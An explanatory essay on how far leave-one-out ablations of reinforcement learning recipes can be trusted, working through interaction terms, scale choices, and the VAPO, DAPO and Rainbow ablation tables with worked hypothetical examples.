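# How far to trust leave-one-out ablations of reinforcement learning recipes

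## What a leave-one-out ablation measures

In a leave-one-out ablation, the experimenter rebuilds a system once for each of its parts, leaving that part out, and records how far performance falls. Reinforcement learning researchers now commonly defend new methods this way, because a new method is often a bundle of ideas. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six separate improvements to an agent that plays Atari games, then removed them one at a time. Papers on language models that reason through mathematics problems now report the same kind of ablation.

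In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to get more reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation. For an Atari agent, the actions are joystick moves and the reward comes from the game. For a language model, the situation is a question plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A checker usually gives the reward once, at the end, by comparing the final answer with the correct one.

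A run is one training from start to finish. The model answers a batch of questions, the checker scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. The cycle then repeats, often for thousands of steps. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses before the run, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It affects the order of the questions and which answers the model samples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores.

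A recipe is the full set of training choices in a run, and a trick is one component that an experimenter can change separately. Recipes contain many tricks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists six changes to the standard algorithm in the recipes for the open-source model OLMo 3 and five for Mistral's model Magistral.

### Two algorithms and six tricks

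Most recipes for reasoning models start from one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, trains two networks together. The policy writes the answers, and the value model predicts the reward that a partly written answer will earn. The advantage is how much the outcome exceeds that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It limits these changes by clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved more than a set fraction, usually 20 percent, in the favoured direction. Another setting, λ, controls how much the advantage depends on the actual reward rather than the value model's predictions. When λ is below 1, a reward at the end of a long answer affects early tokens less than later ones.

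Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model, a network typically about as large as the policy. The model answers each question several times, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more answers per question than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

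*DAPO* (2025), a recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University built on GRPO, includes four of the tricks that recur in ablation tables. It is still a reference point, for example in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which describes it by the same four changes.

- Asymmetric clipping, or "clip higher", raises the limit on how much a token can gain in one update and leaves the lower limit alone. Under the usual limit a token with a probability of 1 percent can reach only 1.2 percent, so unusual lines of reasoning grow slowly and the model's answers become nearly identical.
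- Token-level loss averages the training signal over all the tokens in a group of answers. Original GRPO averages within each answer first, which gives a token in a long answer less weight.
- Dynamic sampling throws out questions that the model answers all right or all wrong, because every advantage in such a group is zero, and keeps drawing until the batch is full.
- An overlong penalty lowers the reward gradually as an answer nears the length limit, from nothing at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480. It replaces a flat punishment for every answer that the limit cuts off.

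The fifth trick, advantage normalization, divides advantages by a standard deviation. GRPO uses the standard deviation within each group, while some recipes use that of the whole batch. The sixth, value pretraining, trains the value model on answers from a frozen policy before PPO begins, so it applies only to recipes with a value model. It addresses a failure of PPO that Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced to the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. The reward model has learned to score only finished answers, so the copy underrates unfinished ones, and this bias pushes the policy toward short answers.

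The usual test for these recipes is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer that a program can check. A model samples its answers, so whether a single attempt succeeds is partly luck. Papers therefore report avg@k, the percentage of correct answers when the model attempts each problem k times. An avg@32 score averages 960 attempts, but they cover only 30 problems, so one problem that goes from never solved to always solved adds 3.3 points.

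### The drop and its two rivals

Write f for the final score of a recipe. The drop for trick i is

D_i = f(all tricks) − f(all tricks except i).

Researchers also credit tricks in two other ways. An add-one test adds a single trick to the plain baseline and measures f(only i) − f(no tricks). A cumulative ablation adds the tricks one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in score. The main table in *DAPO* is cumulative. Plain GRPO scores 30 on AIME 2024. The score rises to 36 after adding overlong filtering (ignoring answers cut off by the length limit), then to 38 with clip higher, 41 with the overlong penalty, 42 with token-level loss and 50 with dynamic sampling.

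A hypothetical recipe with three tricks shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose its scores are exact. The baseline scores 30. Trick A alone raises the score to 40, B alone to 39 and C alone to 32. A and B together score 42, A and C 48, B and C 47, and all three 50.

| Trick | Added alone | Cumulative, order A, B, C | Cumulative, order C, B, A | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
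| A | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 20 | 13 |

Adding C on its own barely helps, but removing it from the full recipe hurts performance more than removing any other trick. Both figures are correct. They differ because the tricks interact, meaning the effect of each depends on which others are present.

The cumulative columns always add up to the full gain of 20 points, but how they divide it depends on the order in which the tricks are added. B earns 2 points in one order and 15 in the other. The first trick in a cumulative ablation receives its add-one gain, and the last receives its leave-one-out drop. So in *DAPO*, the 8 points for dynamic sampling are a leave-one-out drop, the 6 points for overlong filtering are an add-one gain, and the three figures in between are neither.

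### Removing a trick means choosing a replacement

Leaving a trick out of a training run means replacing it, because something else has to do its job. The size of the drop in performance therefore depends on the replacement.

In *Rainbow*, for example, the drop in performance from removing "noisy" layers is the difference between two exploration rules. Earlier agents of its type explored by taking a random action with some small probability, ε. Rainbow instead uses noisy layers, which add random variation inside the network, and sets ε to zero. Deleting only these layers would have left the agent with no deliberate exploration, so Hessel and colleagues put random actions back. They also chose a new schedule for these experiments, in which ε fell to 0.01 within the first 250,000 frames of play, where the original agent had taken 4 million frames to reach 0.1. A different schedule could have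 given a different drop.

The same thing happens in recipes for language models. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes seven changes to PPO and includes a leave-one-out table for them. One change, "group sampling", fills each batch with 512 questions and 16 answers to each, while the plain PPO baseline uses 8,192 questions with one answer each. Both batches contain 8,192 answers, so removing group sampling only changes how the answers are distributed across questions.

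Another of the seven lets the policy and the value model use different values of λ. Removing it means giving both the same λ, but that shared value still has to be chosen. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point drop in its ablation to rewards that fade exponentially as they pass back through a long answer, which happens only when λ is below 1. Setting λ to 1 for both networks would be an equally valid removal and would avoid that problem, though it might well cause others, since a lower λ speeds up the policy's learning.

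Some tricks have no obvious default to revert to. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared normalizing advantages by group, by batch and not at all. Someone who wants to remove batch-level normalization could revert to either of the other two. In their setup all three performed about equally, so the choice would have mattered little, but they had to run all three to find that out. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablation studies, notes in its instructions that an ablation can change a part as well as remove it.

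Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they disable a component of a trained network. Their estimate of its importance depends on whether they replace its output with zero or with its average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms performance least, on the grounds that any other replacement adds damage of its own. The analogous rule for a training recipe would be to revert each trick to the best simple alternative available. That takes more work, and anyone promoting a new trick has an incentive to choose a weak default, which makes the drop larger. At a minimum, a leave-one-out table needs to list the default and its settings in each row.

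### Three questions for one table

People use leave-one-out tables to decide whether to keep a trick in a recipe, to estimate how much of the recipe's gain it caused, and to predict whether it will help in a different recipe.

A drop directly addresses only the first. The formula compares the score with the trick to the score without it, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding whether to keep it. *VAPO* scores 60 on AIME 2024 with clip higher and 46 without it. Anyone training the same model in the same way should probably keep clip higher, if the 14-point difference exceeds run-to-run variation. The answer holds for that training length, those hyperparameters and that default, and for removing one trick at a time. In the invented recipe, removing A lowers the score by 3 points and removing B lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 18.

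The second question is how much credit each change deserves, and using the drops to answer it can produce absurd results. Plain PPO scores 5 in the same experiments, so the seven changes in *VAPO* together add 55 points. Their drops are 49, 27, 15, 14, 7, 6 and 5, which add up to 123. If value pretraining accounted for 49 of the 55 points, only 6 would remain for the other six changes, whose drops total 74. Reading drops as shares of the credit is nevertheless common, and the instructions in *AblationBench* describe ablations as attempts to "attribute the method's performance to its major components". Hessel and colleagues were more careful in 2017, and wrote of each component's contribution "in the context of this specific combination".

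That qualification matters most for the third question, which can't be answered from a single table. *DAPO* and *VAPO* both raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, train the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and report avg@32 on AIME 2024. Adding clip higher raises the score by 2 points in *DAPO*, while removing it lowers the score by 14 in *VAPO*. For token-level loss, the changes are 1 point and 7 points. Part of the difference may come from the algorithms, since *DAPO* builds on GRPO and *VAPO* on PPO, and part may come from comparing cumulative steps with leave-one-out drops. The published numbers aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

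Changing the model can even reverse the sign of a trick's effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested tricks separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Raising the clipping limit ("clip higher") helped the versions that had already had further training after pretraining, but on the base versions it did little for exploration and sometimes lowered accuracy. Token-level loss, compared on the 8-billion-parameter model, helped the base version, while the older averaging method mostly did better on the further-trained version. The clip-higher result differs from those of *DAPO* and *VAPO*, which both report gains from it on a base model. Model size, training data or the rest of the recipe could explain the difference, since all of them vary between the experiments. Anyone using the trick in a new recipe would have to run the comparison again.

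## Why the drops do not add up when tricks interact

A recipe with two tricks has four possible versions: neither trick, A only, B only, or both. Write their scores as f(none), f(A), f(B) and f(AB). If the tricks had no influence on each other, f(AB) would equal the baseline score plus the two separate gains. The interaction is the amount by which f(AB) differs from that:

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

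The drop for A is f(AB) − f(B). Rearranging the formula for I gives

D_A = [f(A) − f(none)] + I.

Each trick's drop is its effect on the baseline plus the interaction, I, and a leave-one-out table shows only their sum. A drop of 10 points could come from a trick that adds 10 points with or without its partner, or from one that adds 10 points only when its partner is present. Adding the drops for A and B counts I twice, but the total gain, f(AB) − f(none), includes it only once. With two tricks, the sum of the drops minus the total gain is therefore I.

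Three invented cases show how far drops can stray from the tricks' separate effects.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Drop for A | Drop for B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 40 | 50 | 50 | 51 | −9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Complementarity | 40 | 41 | 41 | 55 | +13 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| A helps alone, hurts in the bundle | 40 | 46 | 52 | 50 | −8 | −2 | 4 | 10 |

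In the redundant recipe, removing either trick alone lowers the score by 1 point. Someone who concludes from these small drops that both tricks are useless, and removes both, loses 11 points. In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) found a real example in the tuned settings of a transformer language model. They could attribute most of the improvement over the default settings to the initial learning rate. But when they asked how much tuning each setting could achieve, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction. Tuning momentum instead would have produced a similar improvement.

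In the complementary recipe, the same four scores would make both tricks look nearly worthless in add-one tests and make each look responsible for almost the whole gain in removal tests. In the last case, A raises the baseline from 40 to 46 but lowers B's score from 52 to 50. A's drop is therefore negative, which is useful because it shows that the recipe is better without A.

Clinical researchers had the same difficulty with "dismantling" studies, which remove parts of a therapy. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. One group received the full treatment, another received it without one component, and a third received only behavioural activation, the scheduling of rewarding activities. With 50 patients in each group, the trial found no significant differences.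 Some observers concluded that behavioural activation was sufficient, but every group received it, so the trial could only show what the other components added to it. Watkins and Newbold call such a result a "simple effect", meaning an effect with the other components held at one setting, and a drop in a leave-one-out ablation is also a simple effect.

### From two tricks to many

With three tricks, the interaction between A and B can itself change when C is present. Wever and colleagues use a standard decomposition, the Möbius transform, that handles any number of tricks. It gives every set of tricks S a term m(S), so that the score of a recipe is the sum of the terms for all the sets it contains:

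f(T) = Σ m(S), over all S inside T,

where m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) f(L), over all L inside S.

Here |S| is the number of tricks in S. The term for the empty set is the baseline score, the term for one trick is its effect on the baseline, and the term for a pair is the interaction I. A positive interaction means the tricks reinforce each other, and a negative one means they overlap.

Removing trick i deletes every term that involves i and leaves the rest unchanged, so the drop D_i is the sum of m(S) over every set S that contains i. In a recipe with seven tricks, that sum has 64 terms (the trick's own effect, 6 pairs, 15 triples and 42 larger combinations), and D_i alone does not determine how much each one contributes.

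In the hypothetical recipe from the previous section, which went from 30 to 50 with tricks A, B and C, the tricks add 10, 9 and 2 when used alone. A and B overlap (−7), while C reinforces both A and B (+6 each). The three-way term is −6, so the reinforcement shrinks when all three are present. Removing C from the full recipe therefore lowers the score by 2 + 6 + 6 − 6 = 8, and removing A lowers it by 10 − 7 + 6 − 6 = 3.

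Adding up the drops counts each pair interaction twice, each three-way term three times, and so on. The total gain counts each once. The difference is

sum of drops − total gain = Σ (|S| − 1) m(S), over sets of two or more tricks.

For the hypothetical recipe, this is (−7 + 6 + 6) + 2 × (−6) = −7, which matches the sum of the drops (13) minus the gain (20).

The Shapley value instead splits each interaction equally among the tricks involved, so the shares add up to the total gain. Computing it exactly requires scoring every combination of tricks, which means 128 recipes for seven tricks. Far fewer interaction terms may matter. On four sets of hyperparameter-tuning benchmarks, Wever and colleagues found that combinations of up to three settings captured most of the structure. But those benchmarks do not cover reinforcement learning recipes, and a recipe that fails completely when any one of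 several tricks is missing would have large higher-order interactions.

### Comparing the sum with the total gain

Suppose the tricks have diminishing returns, meaning that a trick never helps more because other tricks were added first. If the recipe is built one trick at a time, in any order, the gains at each step add up to the total gain. A trick's gain at its step is what it adds to the tricks before it, while its drop is what it adds to all the others. Since the tricks before it are among those others, its drop is at most its gain at that step. The drops therefore sum to at most the total gain.

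If every trick instead makes the others more useful, each drop is at least as large as the gain from adding that trick when the recipe is built up one trick at a time. The drops therefore sum to at least the total gain. In the extreme case, removing any one of the n tricks returns the score to the baseline, so each drop equals the total gain and the drops sum to n times that gain.

The sum of the drops supports only limited conclusions about how the tricks interact. If it exceeds the total gain, diminishing returns cannot hold throughout, so at least one trick must sometimes help more when others are present. If it is below the total gain, increasing returns cannot hold throughout, but some pairs may still reinforce each other. In the hypothetical recipe, the drops sum to 13 and the total gain is 20, yet C reinforces both of its partners.

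Tricks can still interact when the drops sum to the total gain, unless there are only two tricks. Suppose the baseline scores 30 and tricks A, B and C each add 5 points alone. A and B together add 6 points more than their separate gains, A and C together add 6 points less, and there are no other interactions. The full recipe scores 45. The drops are 5 for A, 11 for B and −1 for C, which sum to the total gain of 15 because the two interactions cancel. Yet C makes the full recipe worse, and B contributes more than twice what it would alone.

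### The VAPO table

The full leave-one-out table in *VAPO* gives a large mismatch. All scores are avg@32 on AIME 2024.

| Trick removed | Setting in plain PPO | Setting in VAPO | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | None | 50 steps before policy training | 11 | 49 |
| Separate λ for the two networks | 0.95 for both | 1 for the value model, another value for the policy | 33 | 27 |
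| Length-adaptive λ | Policy fixed at 0.95 | 1 − 1/(0.05 × answer length) | 45 | 15 |
| Clip higher | Upper limit 0.2 | Upper limit 0.28 | 46 | 14 |
| Token-level loss | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | 53 | 7 |
| Extra loss on correct answers | None | Imitation term with weight 0.1 | 54 | 6 |
| Group sampling | 8,192 questions, 1 answer each | 512 questions, 16 answers each | 55 | 5 |

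The drops total 123 points against a gain of 55 (from 5 to 60), an excess of 68.

The comparison makes sense only if plain PPO is VAPO with all seven tricks removed, because any other difference would affect the total gain without having a drop of its own. The published settings list no other difference. Plain PPO uses the AdamW optimizer, learning rates of 10⁻⁶ for the policy and 2×10⁻⁶ for the value model, and mini-batches of 512. *VAPO* presents its recipe as seven adjustments to that setup.

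Some ambiguity remains within the seven. *VAPO* does not specify whether its mini-batch of 512 counts questions or answers. If it counts questions, group sampling also changes the number of updates per batch. The row for separate λ does not give the value that the two networks share after the removal. If that value comes from neither plain PPO nor the remaining tricks, the row describes a recipe that the algebra does not cover. The scores may also come from different points in training, since plain PPO's 5 is from "the later stages" and the 11 for the run without value pretraining is that run's maximum.

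An error in the full recipe's score has a large effect on the excess because that score appears in all seven drops. A score one point too high adds 7 points to the sum of the drops and 1 to the total gain, so it adds 6 to the excess. Such an error could explain the whole excess only if the true score were about 49 instead of 60, which is unlikely because three repeats of the full recipe peaked at 60 to 61. *VAPO* reports no repeats for the removals, but each removal's score enters the sum only once, so together those scores would have to be 68 points too low to explain the excess.

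Interactions are therefore the most likely explanation. *VAPO* goes further and describes the combined result as "better than the sum of the individual parts". If the parts are what each trick adds alone, checking this claim would require seven add-one tests, and the table has none. The drops cannot replace those tests, because with three or more tricks, the drops and the separate gains can both sum to more than the total gain. For example, if the pair interactions total −3 points and the three-way term is +2, both sums exceed the total gain by 1 point.

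### Interactions depend on the scale

Part of the excess comes from measuring performance as a percentage, which can't go below 0 or above 100. A common alternative is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 100 percent. They are −2.9 at 5 percent, 0 at 50 percent and +2.9 at 95 percent.

Changing the scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a baseline scores 5 percent, either of two tricks alone raises that to 20, and both together raise it to about 54. In percentage points the interaction is 54 − 20 − 20 + 5 = 19, which looks like strong complementarity. But each trick multiplies the odds of success by 4.75 whether or not the other is present, so in log-odds the interaction is zero. Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many more problems the model will solve. Log-odds are more natural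 for asking whether two tricks work independently, although independent tricks need not multiply the odds.

In log-odds, the drops in the VAPO table become 2.50, 1.11, 0.61, 0.57, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.20. They sum to about 5.5, which is 1.6 times the total gain of 3.35. In percentage points the sum was 2.2 times the gain, so converting to log-odds reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Plain PPO would have to score about 0.6 percent, not 5, for the sum to equal the gain. Log-odds are sensitive to small differences between scores this low. A baseline of 3 percent instead of 5 would add 0.5 to the total gain, though on a 30-problem test the two scores differ by less than one problem's worth of correct answers.

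A scale that stretched low scores even more could remove the excess. But if A helps alone and hurts alongside B, rescaling cannot remove the interaction, because A will still raise the score in one recipe and lower it in the other on any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones.

### Collapse as a cause

The largest drop in the VAPO table comes from a failed run. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed as it did under plain PPO, where its answers became much shorter until they contained no reasoning.

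Yuan and colleagues found that the collapse comes from a value model that assigns too low a value to unfinished answers. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the changes in predicted value that follow it, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step. Since the predictions tend to rise as the answer goes on, most of these changes are positive, and early tokens accumulate more of them. Training then favours early tokens over later ones, and the answers get shorter. Value pretraining, which uses the actual final rewards as targets, stopped the collapse.

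Several of VAPO's other tricks have little effect once answers are short. The clearest example is length-adaptive λ, whose formula gives 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer but exactly 0.95, plain PPO's setting, for a 400-token answer. Token-level loss reweights long answers relative to short ones, so it makes little difference when all the answers are about the same length.

The scores fit this account. Without value pretraining, the other six tricks together lift plain PPO from 5 to 11, a gain of 6 points. With value pretraining in place, removing them one at a time gives drops that total 74 points. The 68-point difference is the entire excess.

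However, collapse cannot explain all of the excess. In recipes that include value pretraining, the other six tricks can have added at most 60 points together, since no score is below zero, yet their drops sum to 74. Some of those six must therefore also reinforce one another. Measuring how much would require a run missing from the table, plain PPO with value pretraining alone. If v is that run's score, value pretraining raises the joint contribution of the other six by 54 − v points, and interactions among those six supply the remaining 14 + v. If v were 5, value pretraining would account for 49 points and interactions among the other six for 19. If v were 29, the split would be 25 and 43. Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, also treat how the seven changes interact as an open question.

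The earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues include a run close to that one. Their recipe, VC-PPO, adds only value pretraining and separate λ values to PPO. They ran the ablation with a context of about 8,000 tokens, on a Qwen2.5-32B model that they had first fine-tuned on a few dozen examples. PPO scored 5.6 on AIME, VC-PPO without separate λ values scored 29.4, and the full VC-PPO scored 41.9. The text describes removing either component, but the table has no row without value pretraining. If x is the missing score, the interaction is 41.9 − 29.4 − x + 5.6, or 18.1 − x. The two tricks are complementary if x is below 18.1 and redundant if it is above. VAPO scored 11 without value pretraining, which makes an x below 18.1 more likely, though its setup was different.

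Even the 29.4 may not be the score for value pretraining alone. It and the accompanying score on GPQA, a science question set, match the results of a separate experiment in which the policy and value model both used λ = 1. Plain PPO used 0.95 for both. If the two results come from the same run, then removing separate λ values did not restore plain PPO's setting, and the interaction formula does not apply to these scores. The λ setting matters because changing the policy's λ from 1 to 0.95, with the value model's held at 1, raised the AIME score from 29.4 to 41.3.

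The amount of value pretraining matters too. After 100 steps of policy training, Yuan and colleagues measured AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 for models with 50, 100 and 150 steps of value pretraining. VAPO's drop of 49 compares 50 steps of value pretraining with none, and another amount might have produced a different drop and different interactions.

A later recipe from the same company suggests that some of VAPO's tricks are less essential than their drops imply. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) scored 62 on AIME 2024 with the same base model. They kept clip higher, token-level loss and group sampling, and trained the value model on actual final rewards. But they fixed the policy's λ at 0.95 and listed no extra loss on correct answers. Removing length-adaptive λ had lowered VAPO's score by 15 points, and removing the extra loss had lowered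 it by 6. They also updated the policy on unfinished answers, in windows of about 8,000 tokens, which may have made length-adaptive λ less necessary. Their value model started from a reward model, and they do not mention value pretraining, though they may still have used it. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO and averaged 38.9 across four mathematics test sets with an adaptive λ and 38.8 with λ fixed at 1. They did not compare the adaptive λ with plain PPO's 0.95.

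## Testing each trick by addition as well as removal: Rainbow and PPO

A leave-one-out table for n tricks needs n + 1 recipes: the full recipe and n versions with one trick removed. Testing n + 1 more, the plain baseline and the baseline with each trick added alone, measures every trick a second time. The drop from removing a trick shows its effect when all the others are present, and the gain from adding it to the baseline shows its effect when they are all absent. This takes about as little compute as any check that can show which tricks interact.

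In the previous section's decomposition, subtracting a trick's add-one gain from its drop leaves only its interaction terms:

D_i − [f(only i) − f(no tricks)] = Σ m(S), over sets of two or more tricks that contain i.

A positive difference means that the trick's benefit mostly depends on the other tricks, and a negative difference means that the other tricks mostly provide the same benefit without it. In the first section's hypothetical recipe, the difference is 3 − 10 = −7 for trick A and 8 − 2 = +6 for trick C.

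Three tricks allow eight possible recipes: the baseline, the full recipe, three that add one trick to the baseline, and three that remove one trick from the full recipe. Testing each trick by addition and removal therefore covers every recipe, and the experimenter can calculate every interaction exactly. With six tricks, the same tests cover only 14 of 64 recipes, and with seven, 16 of 128. The experimenter can then calculate only the sum of each trick's interactions and can't tell which other tricks are responsible.

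Agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence than disagreement, because interactions can cancel. In the previous section's last three-trick example, adding A to the baseline raises the score by 5 points and removing it from the full recipe lowers the score by 5, yet adding A raises the score by 11 when only B is present and lowers it by 1 when only C is present. Disagreement shows an interaction if it exceeds the noise. That noise is larger than for a single drop because the calculation uses more scores. The clearest case is a trick that helps when added to the baseline but hurts in the full recipe, or the reverse, since no change of scale can explain the reversal.

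Khatri and colleagues tested parts of their language-model recipe, ScaleRL, both by adding them and by removing them. Researchers had already used this approach with game-playing agents and simulated robots.

### Six removals on 57 Atari games

Rainbow extends DQN (deep Q-network), an earlier Atari agent. DQN's network estimates the value of each joystick action, meaning the total reward that should follow it, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. It stores its last million steps and trains on random samples of them. Each sample moves an action's estimated value toward a target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The next action's value comes from the target network, a periodically refreshed copy of the main network.

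The six extensions change different parts of this process:

- Double Q-learning uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate its value.
- Prioritized replay samples stored steps more often if the network predicted them badly.
- Multi-step learning counts three steps of actual reward before relying on an estimate.
- Distributional learning predicts a probability for each of 51 possible reward totals, where DQN predicts only the average.
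- A dueling network estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action in it.
- Noisy layers replace random actions as the source of exploration.

Hessel and colleagues trained the full agent and each of the six reduced versions on 57 games, for 200 million frames per game. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 percent and a human expert gets 100 percent, and mainly compared agents by their median score across games. Rainbow's median was 223 percent, against 79 percent for DQN.

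The Rainbow paper does not include a matching set of add-one tests, but it does list median scores for agents with one or two of the tricks. Subtracting the scores of agents that differ by one trick gives rough add-one gains.

| Trick | Effect of removing it from Rainbow | Rough gain from adding it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | Large drop | 23, on top of double Q-learning |
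| Multi-step learning | Large drop | No score listed |
| Distributional learning | Clear drop, but only after 40 million frames | 85 |
| Noisy layers | Drop overall, with small gains in some games | 39 |
| Dueling network | No significant change in the median | 34, on top of double Q-learning |
| Double Q-learning | Little change in the median | 38 |

Prioritized replay has the smallest gain in the right-hand column, but it was one of the two tricks whose removal hurt the full agent most. The full agent beat the versions without prioritized replay and without multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. Dueling and double Q-learning have larger gains when added but mattered less when removed. This could be because they are redundant with other tricks, but the gains also reflect differences in code and tuning, since the scores for double Q-learning, prioritized replay and dueling came from the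 papers that introduced them.

A proper set of add-one tests would have required a lot of compute. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2021) reports that training on one Atari game takes about five days on a GPU. At five runs for each of 57 games, one agent takes 34,200 GPU-hours, so six add-one agents would take about 205,000.

The steady median also hides changes in individual games. Removing double Q-learning raised the score in some games and lowered it in others. The dueling network seemed to help in games where the agent already played far above human level and to hurt in some where it played below. The median can stay the same while half the games improve and half get worse, so a near-zero drop doesn't show that a trick does nothing.

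### Why removing double Q-learning cost so little

Double Q-learning corrects a known tendency to overestimate the values of actions. Suppose several actions are equally good, but the network's estimates of their values contain random errors. The highest estimate probably belongs to an action whose value the network overestimates, so a target that uses it will be too high. Training passes this error back through earlier situations. Double Q-learning has one network choose the action and another estimate its value, which reduces the bias because the two are less likely to overestimate the same action.

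Hessel and colleagues suggested that another part of Rainbow already countered this bias. Their explanation has four steps.

1. The agent trains on rewards clipped to between −1 and +1 per step, with a discount of 0.99. The discounted total can therefore reach 100, and an agent that earns one point every ten steps already expects about 10.
2. Rainbow's 51 possible totals run from −10 to +10. Any probability that belongs above +10 goes to +10 instead, so the predicted average can't exceed 10.
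3. When they compared predictions with the rewards that agents actually collected, the real totals were often above 10. The agent was underestimating them.
4. The ceiling may therefore have offset the overestimation, leaving double Q-learning little to correct.

Double Q-learning may be redundant because of a setting inside another trick, the range of the predicted distribution. Hessel and colleagues noted that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range, but they didn't report testing one. An experiment could train four agents, with and without double Q-learning at both a narrow and a wide range. If Hessel and colleagues are right, removing double Q-learning should hurt performance more when the range is wide.

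But widening the range would also make the agents' predictions coarser. Fifty-one values are 0.4 apart between −10 and +10 but 4 apart between −100 and +100, and keeping the 0.4 spacing over the wider range would take 501 values. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in agents for continuous control tasks. It reports that letting the agent learn its range did about as well as a fixed range on most tasks and better on several. It also gives evidence that no single fixed range suits every policy an agent passes through during training.

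Obando-Ceron and Castro came close to running the missing experiment when they combined Rainbow's other tricks with QR-DQN, a distributional method with no fixed range. Adding each trick generally helped. But they used smaller tasks, and QR-DQN represents the whole distribution differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of the ceiling.

Rainbow's version of double Q-learning may also be weak. Its target network is an older copy of the current network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that DQN with this version still overestimated values in all of 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge. Training two value estimates on different samples, with each supplying the other's targets, raised the aggregate score by 31 percent and beat the older version in 47 games. If so, the small drop from removing double Q-learning from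 Rainbow reflects a partial implementation more than the underlying idea.

But less overestimation did not always mean better play. Using two fully separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but raised the score by only 23 percent. Also giving each network its own stored data reduced overestimation again and substantially hurt performance. Nagarajan and colleagues list the combination with Rainbow's other tricks as an open question.

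Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, point out that overrating every action by the same amount does no harm, since the best action still ranks first, but overrating some actions more than others does. They built a small problem in which ordinary Q-learning can fail on one side and double Q-learning on the other, and wrote that no rule predicts which method will suit a given environment. This fits the mixed results across Atari games. The point about uneven overrating also weakens the last step of the ceiling explanation, because an agent can underestimate its rewards overall and still rank its actions wrongly.

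### Both tests on smaller tasks

Smaller tasks need less compute, which let Obando-Ceron and Castro run both tests many times. They added each trick to DQN and removed each from Rainbow on four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on MinAtar, a set of five Atari games simplified to a 10-by-10 grid. They also searched over learning rates. They ran each version ten times on MinAtar and 100 times on the control tasks, where ten runs had been inconclusive.

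Combining all the tricks was still the best choice overall, but the large benefit of distributional learning on Atari did not carry over to every task. Adding it to DQN sometimes hurt, as in Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and the MinAtar game Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as in MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and the MinAtar game Seaquest. These are four different tasks, so they don't show the trick helping one agent and hurting the other on the same task.

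On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the addition and removal results seem to agree. Plain DQN did poorly, and so did a version of Rainbow without distributional learning, although that version also differed from Rainbow in other ways. Obando-Ceron and Castro concluded that the task seems to require distributional learning.

Add-one gains also depend on baseline choices that aren't usually counted as tricks, such as the loss and the optimizer. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that with Adam, a now-standard optimizer, squared error did much better on all the small tasks, sometimes beating the full Rainbow agent. On 60 Atari games, Adam with squared error was also far better than DQN's original pairing of RMSProp with Huber loss. With RMSProp, however, Huber loss tended to do better than squared error.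 The best loss therefore depends on the optimizer, and some of a trick's measured gain can come from correcting a poor pairing in the baseline. This could happen with distributional learning, because it replaces the loss.

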